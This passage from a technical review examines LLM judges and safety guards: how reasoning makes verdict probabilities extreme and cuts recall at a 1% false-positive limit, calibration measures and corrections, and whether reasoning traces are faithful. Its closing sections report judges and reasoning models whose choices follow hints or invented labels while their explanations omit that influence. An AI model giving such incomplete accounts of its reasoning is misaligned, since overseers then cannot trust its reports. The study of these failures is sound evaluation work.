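The tests covered Llama-3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion, prompted either to reason or to answer directly. They also included three models built to reason: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned judges were a Llama-3-8B safety guard trained on GuardReasoner's examples and two versions of Lynx, which detects made-up claims.

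To read a direct score, Chegini and colleagues ended the prompt with the beginning of the answer, up to the point where the label belongs. They then computed the usual ratio from the probabilities of the two labels, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". For a reasoned score, they let the judge finish its trace, added the same beginning of an answer, and read the same two probabilities. (At strict limits, this worked better than asking the judge to state its confidence as a number.)

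The table gives percentages averaged over each task's collections, weighted by collection size. Recall is measured at a threshold that flags at most 1% of acceptable items.

| Judge | Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoned | Recall, direct | Recall, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, not fine-tuned | Safety | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
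| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | Safety | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Safety | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Made-up claims | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
| K2-Think | Made-up claims | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Lynx-8B | Made-up claims | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but it lowered recall at the 1% limit in all 19. The drop in recall ranged from about 1 point for K2-Think on made-up claims to 26 points for the fine-tuned safety guard.

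For that guard, almost all of the gap arose during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, reasoning lowered Llama-3-8B's recall by only 2.3 points. Fine-tuning then lowered recall by 15.7 points with reasoning and raised it by 8.2 points without. This fits the idea that training on traces that always support the label teaches a judge to be certain. But fine-tuning did not always widen the gap, since Lynx-8B improved on its base model by similar amounts with and without reasoning.

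At its default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned guard with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe items but flagged 15.3% of safe ones. If all the flagged items had had the same score, flagging a random one in 15 of them would have met the 1% limit on safe items flagged and caught about 5% of unsafe items. The guard caught 13.8% at that limit, so its high scores still helped separate unsafe items from safe ones, but far less than its scores without reasoning did. On XSTest, a collection of harmful questions and harmless ones with alarming words, the guard with reasoning caught 97.4% of harmful responses at the default threshold and none at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at that limit.

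When the limit on false positives is looser, reasoned verdicts often catch up with direct ones. At a 5% limit, QwQ-32B's recall on made-up claims was 69.1% with reasoning and 65.6% without. At the same limit, the fine-tuned safety guard still had lower recall with reasoning (46.0%) than without (62.6%). A developer therefore needs to compare the two modes at the false-positive rate that is acceptable for the service.

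### When the reasoning judge is already strict enough

Reasoning can help even at 1%, as it did on CovidQA, a collection of questions about COVID-19. QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the made-up claims with reasoning and 26.6% without it. K2-Think and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 gained 36 and 43 points.

Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the small number of false alarms. With reasoning, QwQ-32B flagged only 2.4% of acceptable answers on CovidQA at its default threshold, so it was already close to the limit. Extreme scores do little harm if almost all of them are right. In the imaginary case above, a reasoning judge that gave 0.99 to only 8 safe items could keep all 80 of its correct flags.

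A low default rate doesn't guarantee this result. With reasoning, Lynx-8B flagged only 4.2% of acceptable CovidQA answers, but its recall at the 1% limit was 57.4%, against 68.8% without it, apparently because the few answers it wrongly flagged ranked too high.

### How a wrong verdict becomes certain

Chegini and colleagues interrupted traces after every token and forced the judge to give its verdict at that point, to see where the certainty comes from. For one safe prompt, Llama-3-8B gave "unsafe" a probability of 9% before it began to reason, and this climbed steadily to 99% by the end of the trace. They found the same pattern in several models and on both tasks when they averaged many false alarms.

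Some of this climb comes from how the items were selected. An item counts as a false alarm only if its final probability is above 50%, so a group of false alarms will tend to show rising probabilities whatever the judge does. It is more telling that the wrong verdicts ended near 100%, since 60% or 70% would also have counted as false alarms. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned guard gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, including for items it got wrong.

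Reasoning also made false alarms less common. On the safety tests, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged 63 new ones, which left 453 false alarms. These were hard to distinguish from correct flags.

For QwQ-32B, Chegini and colleagues also plotted the log of p / (1 − p), which equals the gap between the two logits and spreads out scores close to 1. With reasoning, more of the safe items scored at the far upper end of this scale, so ties and rounding can't explain the whole loss of recall.

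Chegini and colleagues recovered part of the loss by telling the judges to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, recall with reasoning at the 1% limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction probably works because the judge can apply it while reasoning and give a doubtful case a "safe" verdict, which removes that case from the top of the ranking.

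Direct verdicts gained less from the instruction than reasoned verdicts did, but stayed ahead overall. K2-Think may have been an exception on ToxicChat, where its recall was 55.0% with reasoning and the instruction, compared with 49.4% for direct verdicts in the main tests, which didn't include the instruction.

### The same pattern in other guards

Na measured recall at the same 1% limit for LeanGuard, a small encoder that labels without reasoning, and for GuardReasoner-1B. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. Their average F1 scores were within a point of each other, so a comparison of F1 alone would have missed this difference.

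The figures are close to the 40.0% and 13.8% that Chegini and colleagues found for their fine-tuned guard. The agreement is encouraging, but the studies are not independent, since all of these guards were trained on GuardReasoner's examples and the test collections largely overlap. Chegini and colleagues' comparison is better controlled because it uses the same model in both modes, while Na's uses two different kinds of model.

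In the ResponseGuard study, Na examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, which judges images as well as text. The model gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, and at a 1% false-positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

A direct guard with graded scores can still raise too many false alarms if its threshold is low. Na had ResponseGuard check a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stop the answer when the score passed 0.5. It interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check is another chance of a false alarm, so a guard that checks after every sentence needs a higher threshold than one that judges an answer once.

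### Do newer models show the same effect?

Models built to reason were affected at least as much as older ones. On safety, QwQ-32B and K2-Think each lost about 24 points of recall at the 1% limit, and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 lost 18. Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size that reasoned only because of the prompt, lost 12.

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) worked with later models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. They too describe the probabilities after a reasoning trace as sharply peaked, and they found little benefit in weighting verdicts by likelihood. Instead, they had the judge reason several times and counted its votes.

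None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may make fewer confident errors and so behave more like QwQ-32B on CovidQA. But the narrowing happens because a verdict follows from the argument before it, and that is also true of a strong judge.

### Can several traces bring the doubt back?

If the judge's uncertainty shows up as variation between its reasoning traces, sampling several traces should reveal it. In the opening example, about 6 of 10 traces would end in "unsafe", and their average score would be close to the hidden 0.60.

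Dadkhahi and colleagues use such votes to compare two answers. They point out that a majority vote treats a result of 5 to 4 like one of 9 to 0. Their method keeps the difference by calculating a margin from the votes a and b for the two answers:

margin = ½ × ln((a + 1) / (b + 1))

This gives 1.15 for a 9 to 0 vote and 0.09 for a 5 to 4 vote. A second number measures how often the judge called a tie. The method uses a small set of labelled comparisons to learn how these two numbers relate to the right answer, and picks the verdict with the smallest expected error. The judge sees the answers in one order for half of the votes and in the reverse order for the other half, so a preference for the first position cancels out.

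The labelled comparisons are necessary because the votes depend on the prompt as well as the answers, so the same number of tie votes means something different under each prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 336 pairs of translations that people had judged equally good. Under three slightly different prompts, the model called a tie in 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of its verdicts.

The method consistently had smaller errors than majority voting and the other tested ways of combining votes. It matched or beat individual human raters when measured against the consensus of several people. So for comparisons of answers, repeated traces contain useful information that a single trace doesn't show.

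TRACT also tested averaging the scores from several traces. Averaging improved judges with ordinary training but hardly changed the TRACT judge. A single trace from the TRACT judge still beat the average of several from the ordinary judge trained on the same data, so better training can replace some of the repeated sampling, at least for judges of this size.

The cost of extra traces depends on how the developer pays. For a judge with a 1,000-token prompt and 300-token traces, ten traces take about three times as much arithmetic as one, because the system has to read the prompt only once. They may take hardly any longer if the chip writes all ten together. But if a provider charges five times as much for written tokens as for read ones, a verdict with ten traces is 16 times as expensive as a direct one, compared with 2.5 times for a single trace.

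Ten yes/no votes also give a score with only 11 possible values. Suppose 95% of the traces for one item would end in "unsafe", and 100% of the traces for another would. The first item still has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of getting ten "unsafe" votes, which would tie it with the second. Detecting unsafe items under a strict false-positive limit depends on such differences at the top of the ranking.

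Once a guard model has reasoned, repeated sampling may reveal little remaining doubt about its verdict. When Na sampled five traces per item from GuardReasoner-VL, two traces for the same item led to different verdicts in 2.5% of cases for text and 7.8% for images. With GuardReasoner-1B, a majority vote over several traces changed the verdict on about 5% of items.

If two traces disagree in 2.5% of cases on average, few items can have mixed votes. Mixed items would make up 5% of the total if they all split evenly, or about 14% if they all split nine to one. The rest would keep an average score near 0 or 1 however many traces the guard wrote. Averaging could therefore lower the rank of a false alarm with mixed votes, but a safe item that the guard calls unsafe in every trace would stay at the top.

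Neither Na nor Dadkhahi and colleagues measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate after averaging traces, so we don't know how much of the lost recall averaging would restore in a guard. A direct score from the same judge takes less compute than one extra trace and is already graded, so combining direct and reasoned verdicts is worth trying before averaging.

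## How well does a judge's confidence match its accuracy?

Most judges are more confident than they should be. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open models grade students' answers in chemistry and other science subjects. 86% of the confidence scores were above 0.8, but only about three quarters of the verdicts were right.

Model developers seldom publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none in any of them. Anyone who wants to rely on a judge's confidence therefore has to check it against labelled verdicts.

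### Three judges, ten verdicts

In this section, confidence means the judge's confidence in its own verdict, whatever that verdict is. A guard that gives "unsafe" a score of 0.1 and labels the item safe has a confidence of 0.9 in that label.

Suppose a judge gives five verdicts at a confidence of 0.9, of which four are right, and five at 0.6, of which two are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more:

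ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

In this example, the average gap between the judge's confidence and its accuracy is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

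Brier score = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both measures. A judge that always reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy, so a score above 0.25 means the judge's confidence is worse than no information.

AUROC is a common measure of ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the judge above with two others that give the same ten verdicts but report different confidence.

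| Judge | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.9 for five verdicts, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 for the six right ones, 0.98 for the four wrong ones | 0.39 | 0.384 | 1.00 |

The constant judge is perfectly calibrated, since it always reports 60% confidence and 60% of its verdicts are right. But its confidence can't help a developer choose which verdicts a person should recheck. The overconfident judge overstates its accuracy by almost 40 points, yet a confidence threshold of 0.985 separates all its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

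Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy, as the constant judge does. The Brier score is harder to game this way and rates the constant judge slightly worse than the mixed one. But it still rates the overconfident judge worst, so neither ECE nor the Brier score can replace a measure of ranking.

### Where the confidence comes from

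A developer can measure a judge's confidence by reading the token probability of its verdict, asking it to state a number, or running it several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict. The last two methods need only the judge's text, so they work with any commercial interface. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, as some do. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but describes stated confidence as the only measure available for many widely used models. Repeated sampling is also possible with those models, but it multiplies the cost.

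Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared all three sources on the same grading task, in which the judge decided whether a student answer satisfied one item of a rubric. The judge gave a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. For the repeated samples, they ran the judge five times and used the majority verdict's share of the votes as the confidence score.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, models up to 20 billion parameters | AUROC, models from 70 billion |
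|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Five samples | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The judge's stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on all three collections of answers, for both small and large models. For the large models, token probability ranked the verdicts slightly better on two of the three collections, though it was much worse calibrated.

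Repeated sampling did poorly because the votes hardly varied. All five agreed in 89.5% of cases, which counts as a confidence of 100%. Average confidence was about 97%, but about 74% of the verdicts were right. This 23-point gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE. A judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 100%, which is also why extra traces revealed so little uncertainty in Na's guards.

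None of the three sources ranked the verdicts well. In the best run, a teacher willing to accept errors in 5% of the automatic grades could have left only 19.5% of the grading to the judge.

More reasoning had no consistent effect on calibration. GPT-OSS-120B, the best-calibrated model, had almost the same expected calibration error (ECE) at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The reasoning version of Qwen3-80B was better calibrated than the non-reasoning version on long chemistry answers (ECE of 0.142 against 0.197), but worse on both collections of short answers. The two versions were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

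### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token probabilities, in this case for comparisons between two answers. The test used 490 pairs. In one version, the judge stated the probability that answer A was better than answer B. In the other, it chose a letter, and Landesberg read the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The table groups the pairs by the resulting probability and shows how often A was the better answer.

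| Probability given to A | Stated: mean | Stated: A better | Token: mean | Token: A better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error over the five rows is 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. These means count each row equally, whereas the ECE weights rows by the number of pairs they contain. Most token probabilities fell in the top and bottom rows, where the errors were large, so their ECE would probably be higher than 0.27.

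Chegini and colleagues at Apple reached the opposite conclusion about guards. They asked QwQ-32B for a safety label and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same prompt, then scored each item by either the stated confidence or the label's token probability. The table shows the percentage of unsafe items the guard caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Score | Direct verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|
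| Token probability | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated number | 10.0 | 15.5 |

Without reasoning, the stated number identified no unsafe items on five of the nine test collections. Reasoning raised the recall of the stated number but lowered the recall of the token probability, which reasoning pushes towards 0 or 1. With reasoning, the stated number did better than the token probability on three collections. On one of them, OpenAI's moderation set, the stated number identified 29.0% of unsafe items, compared with 6.7% for the token probability.

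The two studies measured different things. Landesberg's figure measures how well confidence matches results on average, while recall at 1% depends only on how the guard ranks the few safe items with the highest scores. Models tend to state round numbers, and if too many safe items tie at the top, no useful threshold meets the 1% limit. Rounding hardly affects calibration, since rounding to the nearest 5% changes a confidence by at most 2.5 points. Chegini and colleagues also attribute the problem to coarse numbers, because the stated and token scores rank items similarly overall, with a rank correlation above 0.8.

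Rounding is only part of the explanation. In Landesberg's test, the token probabilities also ranked the pairs poorly. A was better in 31% of the pairs in the bottom row and 61% in the top row, compared with 12% and 76% for stated probabilities. The type of task and the model probably matter too. For a guard with a strict limit on false alarms, token probability is still the better choice where it is available. A stated number is better for a person who wants to know roughly how far to trust one comparison, though it tends to be too confident. When Landesberg asked a judge for ranges that should contain the right score 95% of the time, the ranges contained it 74% of the time.

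### Good scores and poor choices

Landesberg's main finding concerns choosing the best of several answers to one prompt, a common use of judges. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, without explanation. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. Landesberg then measured how much the judge's choices improved on random ones:

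recovery = (quality of chosen answer − quality of random answer) / (quality of best answer − quality of random answer)

averaging each quality over all prompts. Perfect choices give 100% and random ones give 0%. GPT-5 reached only 21.0%, and it picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, when guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time.

The overall correlation is misleading because it mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. About three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores, and 81% of the variation in the reference scores, was between prompts. Detecting these differences can raise a judge's overall correlation, but it doesn't help the judge choose among four answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only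 0.27.

Ties made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to both answers in 67% of pairs. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four a score of 85, the developer has to pick at random and gets a quality of 0.74 on average.

On 7,000 pairs, asking for a direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when judges had to find the best of four answers, they did worse by comparing all six pairs than by scoring each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores, and GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores. The best-of-four tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, but they show that a developer should test a judge on the kind of choice it will have to make.

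Telling the judge to think step by step didn't help here either. On 300 prompts, its accuracy fell from 39% to 35%, a drop small enough to be chance, although it wrote 287 tokens instead of 6. Choosing a stronger judge made a much larger difference. GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% of the possible improvement on a sample of 500 prompts, while Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%.

### Correcting overconfident scores

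If a judge's scores are in a sensible order but too extreme, a developer can adjust them afterwards. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts a score s into a logit, divides it by a constant T called the temperature, and converts the result back:

z = ln(s / (1 − s))

corrected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Temperature scaling adjusts a yes/no judge's confidence by dividing z, the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, by a temperature T before converting it to a probability. A developer usually chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled verdicts. Values of T above 1 pull scores towards 0.5, and values below 1 push them towards 0 or 1.

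Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a temperature of 1.75 to correct the scores of BERT-as-a-Judge, their small encoder that checks answers against a reference. A score of 0.95 has a logit of 2.94. Dividing that by 1.75 gives 1.68, which corresponds to a corrected score of 0.84. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.93, and 0.5 stays the same. The encoder's raw scores were already fairly well calibrated, and the correction made their calibration almost perfect. The labels behind this result came from a larger model that agreed with human labels in 97.5% of cases.

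Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve AUROC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate, or the choice of the best answer. Landesberg tried other order-preserving corrections on five judges. The corrections raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

Temperature scaling also couldn't repair the overconfident judge in the first table, because its wrong verdicts would need a much lower confidence and temperature scaling always leaves a score above 0.5 above 0.5. Platt scaling can move a score from above 0.5 to below it by replacing z/T with a × z + b, where b shifts all the logits up or down. The extra constant makes the correction more flexible but also more dependent on the data used to fit it.

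### Does a correction work on another task?

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked judges for the probability that an answer was correct, then tested whether a correction fitted to these probabilities on one task also worked on another. The eight tasks included mathematics, computer code, summaries and general knowledge. The main test used eight small judges, which gives 448 combinations of judge, original task and new task.

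| Correction | Mean change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from 16 labelled answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 labelled answers on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Temperature scaling carried over fairly well from one task to another, but Platt scaling often did not. In a fifth of the Platt fits on other tasks, the constant a was close to zero, so the correction gave nearly every answer the same confidence. That confidence was close to the share of correct answers on the task used for fitting, which may be far from the share on the new task.

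The improvements are less impressive given how poor the uncorrected scores were. Their Brier score averaged 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always giving a probability of 0.5. A temperature fitted on another task reduced it to 0.267, and one fitted on 16 new labels reduced it to 0.243. Much of the gain probably came from moving very overconfident scores towards 0.5, which helps on almost any task.

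Better judges have less to gain from a confidence correction fitted on another task. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299 (lower is better), and Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55% of cases worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the same method raised its score by 0.052. Fitting Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new task instead lowered its score by 0.052. Claude was the only judge of its kind in the test, and each result is based on only 24 answers, so only the averages are informative.

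Afrin and Shihab found only a weak link between a correction's failure on a new task and the difference in the share of correct answers between the two tasks. The correlation was 0.25, which could have been chance, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. They also show that a judge's calibration can differ between tasks even when the share of correct answers is the same. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75. On one task, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are correct. On another, those percentages are reversed. Half the answers are correct on each task, but the judge is perfectly calibrated on the first and off by 50 points on the second. Measuring the share of correct answers also requires labels, which are more useful for fitting a new temperature.

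Correcting a judge's confidence scores can also worsen decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5, Platt scaling pushed many scores below 0.5. The share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the combined penalty for errors and unanswered cases rose by over 40%. Developers who correct the scores therefore need to choose the threshold again.

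### The same answer under a different prompt

Even on a single task, the comparison between stated confidence and token probabilities can depend on how the researcher measures them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer factual questions and state their confidence. They then kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability under different prompts, including the model's original prompt and one that contained little more than the question.

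The average token probability was 0.149 under the bare question and 0.732 under the original prompt. Between the two prompts, the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between stated and token confidence changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size under the bare question, 0.304. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt changed which of the two was better calibrated. Token probability had a lower AUROC than the stated number (0.702) under the bare question (0.568) but a higher one under the original prompt (0.757).

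These models were rating their own answers, and their token probabilities covered whole answers instead of a single verdict, so the effect may be smaller for a judge. But something similar may have happened in the Apple study, where QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning and token probabilities was 8.1% in the main safety tests and 16.8% when the prompt also asked for a stated confidence. Kim and Kang recommend setting the threshold with the same prompt the system will use, because a correction fitted with one prompt didn't work with the other.

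In an experiment closer to judging, they gave the model an answer to a question and had it state how likely that answer was to be correct. On average, the model gave the correct reference answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. It gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22%.

### Confidence as commitment

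Kumaran's results may explain why stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones so weakly. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know", a choice the earlier prompts hadn't mentioned. Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

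This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, that confidence will predict its choices better than it predicts whether its answers are right. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the later choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than guessing (median 0.49). At least in these models, part of stated confidence reflects whether the model will stand by its answer, regardless of whether the answer is right.

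The preference for commitment over correctness was just as strong in the four models that reasoned before answering. In those models, token probability was no longer clearly better than stated confidence at identifying correct answers, and it did worse in 4 of 7 comparisons. Kumaran suggests that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread over its whole trace, so the probability of the final answer captures only a small part of it.

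Kumaran tested models on their own answers, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with judges. If judges behave the same way, a stated confidence of 90% may mainly mean that the judge would keep its verdict when asked again.

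## Does the reasoning trace show what decided the verdict?

A reasoning trace can influence a verdict but omit other things that influenced it, and the reasons it contains can be wrong. Evaluators therefore need to test separately whether the trace influenced the verdict, whether it includes everything that did, and whether its reasons are sound.

Suppose a candidate claims that 17 × 24 = 418. The judge writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, adds them up to 418 by mistake, and accepts the claim. This trace is faithful because its reasoning decided the verdict, but the reasoning is unsound. Now suppose a judge compares two essays and picks the one labelled "written by an expert". In its trace, it gives the essay's clear structure as the reason. The structure really is clear, but the judge would have picked the other essay if someone had swapped the labels. The reason is sound, but the trace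 is unfaithful because it leaves out the label's influence. A reader can find the arithmetic error by checking the sum, but somebody has to swap the labels and run the judge again to find that influence.

*RFEval* (2026) defines faithfulness by two properties that a researcher can test from the text alone. The reasoning and the answer must form one unbroken argument, and inserting different reasoning must change either the reasoning that follows or the answer. The essay judge could pass both tests, because neither checks whether the trace is complete.

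### The hint experiments

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model can follow a misleading feature of its prompt and write reasoning that justifies its answer without mentioning that feature. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models built to reason, comparing their answers to prompts with and without a hint that suggested an answer. The models often followed the hint, but their traces rarely acknowledged it. In these experiments the models reasoned before answering, so putting the reasoning first doesn't ensure that it includes everything that influenced the answer.

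*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can omit the hint and still be faithful, since the answer may depend on the steps it does contain. Counting acknowledgements is also difficult. A model may repeat a hint only to reject it, so the researchers used other models to find traces in which the original model said the hint had influenced its answer. The detector gpt-oss-20b agreed with human annotators in 80% of cases, but the annotators confirmed only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported. GPT-4o agreed with them in 87% of cases, and they confirmed 80% of the acknowledgements it reported.

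These figures imply that about 16% of the traces acknowledged the hint, and that each detector found only around a quarter of those. GPT-4o would have reported an acknowledgement rate of 4% or 5%. When an automatic count gives a rate near zero, acknowledgements may therefore be uncommon rather than absent.

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that a trace and an answer can also contradict each other. Users pressed Qwen3-32B to change its answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, it gave in 12.0% of the time with reasoning and 30.1% without it, so reasoning seems to have helped it resist. But in about half of the cases in which it first gave in, its trace still ended on the correct option, so the trace can't have decided those answers. Grade-school mathematics was an exception, because the chain of calculations ends in the answer itself.

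### Labels that change verdicts

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six judges. They used 100 pairs of factual answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They added invented labels after each pair, for example dating the first text to 2025 and the second to 1950. Then they swapped the labels and changed nothing else.

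The size of the effect is the difference in how often the judge picks the first text when its label changes. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o picked the first factual answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer had the 2025 label and in 42 when it had the 1950 label, a shift of 30 points. The table shows the shifts towards the newer label for five of the six judges, and how often their explanations mentioned the date.

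| Judge | Factual answers: shift (points) | Factual answers: date mentioned (%) | Stories: shift (points) | Stories: date mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date.

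A shift of 30 points means the label changed at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts, and more if some moved the other way. None of its explanations for those verdicts mentioned the date. Weighing the date could be reasonable, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be outdated, but that would be a reason to mention it.

Qwen3 mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations of factual answers, yet its verdicts still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning a cue doesn't stop it from affecting the verdict. The 57% also doesn't show that Qwen3 was open about the date's influence, because it is an average over all explanations, and the mentions may have come mostly from pairs whose verdict stayed the same.

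A judge can also mention a label that has no measurable effect. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Qwen3 mentioned them in 46% of its explanations of factual answers and Gemma in 25%, but the labels shifted their choices by only −3 and 0 points, respectively. A reader who searched the explanations for bias would have suspected the ethnicity labels and missed GPT-4o's reliance on the date.

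Labels swayed judges more on stories than on factual answers, with an average shift of 23 points compared with 18 across all types of label. Judges also mentioned the labels less often on stories, in 2% of explanations compared with 10%. The largest shift in the study came from labels that described the writers of two stories as educated or uneducated. These labels moved Qwen3's choices by 74 points, and it mentioned them 13% of the time.

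*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither model ever mentioned a label. It adds little independent support for the GPT-4o result, because the two papers share authors and most of their GPT-4o figures are identical. The Gemini results are new. The date label shifted Gemini's choices by 16 points on factual answers and 4 points on stories. Labels attributing one story to a person and the other to a language model shifted its choices by 22 points.

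### The choice came before the reason

Both papers' prompts asked the judge for the number of the better response, followed by "a brief explanation of why this response is better". The explanation is a rationale, written too late to influence the choice, although both papers describe their results as evidence about chain-of-thought reasoning. The experiments show that rationales omit influences, but they don't show whether the same judges would mention the label in a trace written before the verdict.

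The wording of the prompt probably lowered the number of mentions too. A judge that has to explain why a response is better will tend to describe the response, and the prompt has no instruction to report what else affected the choice.

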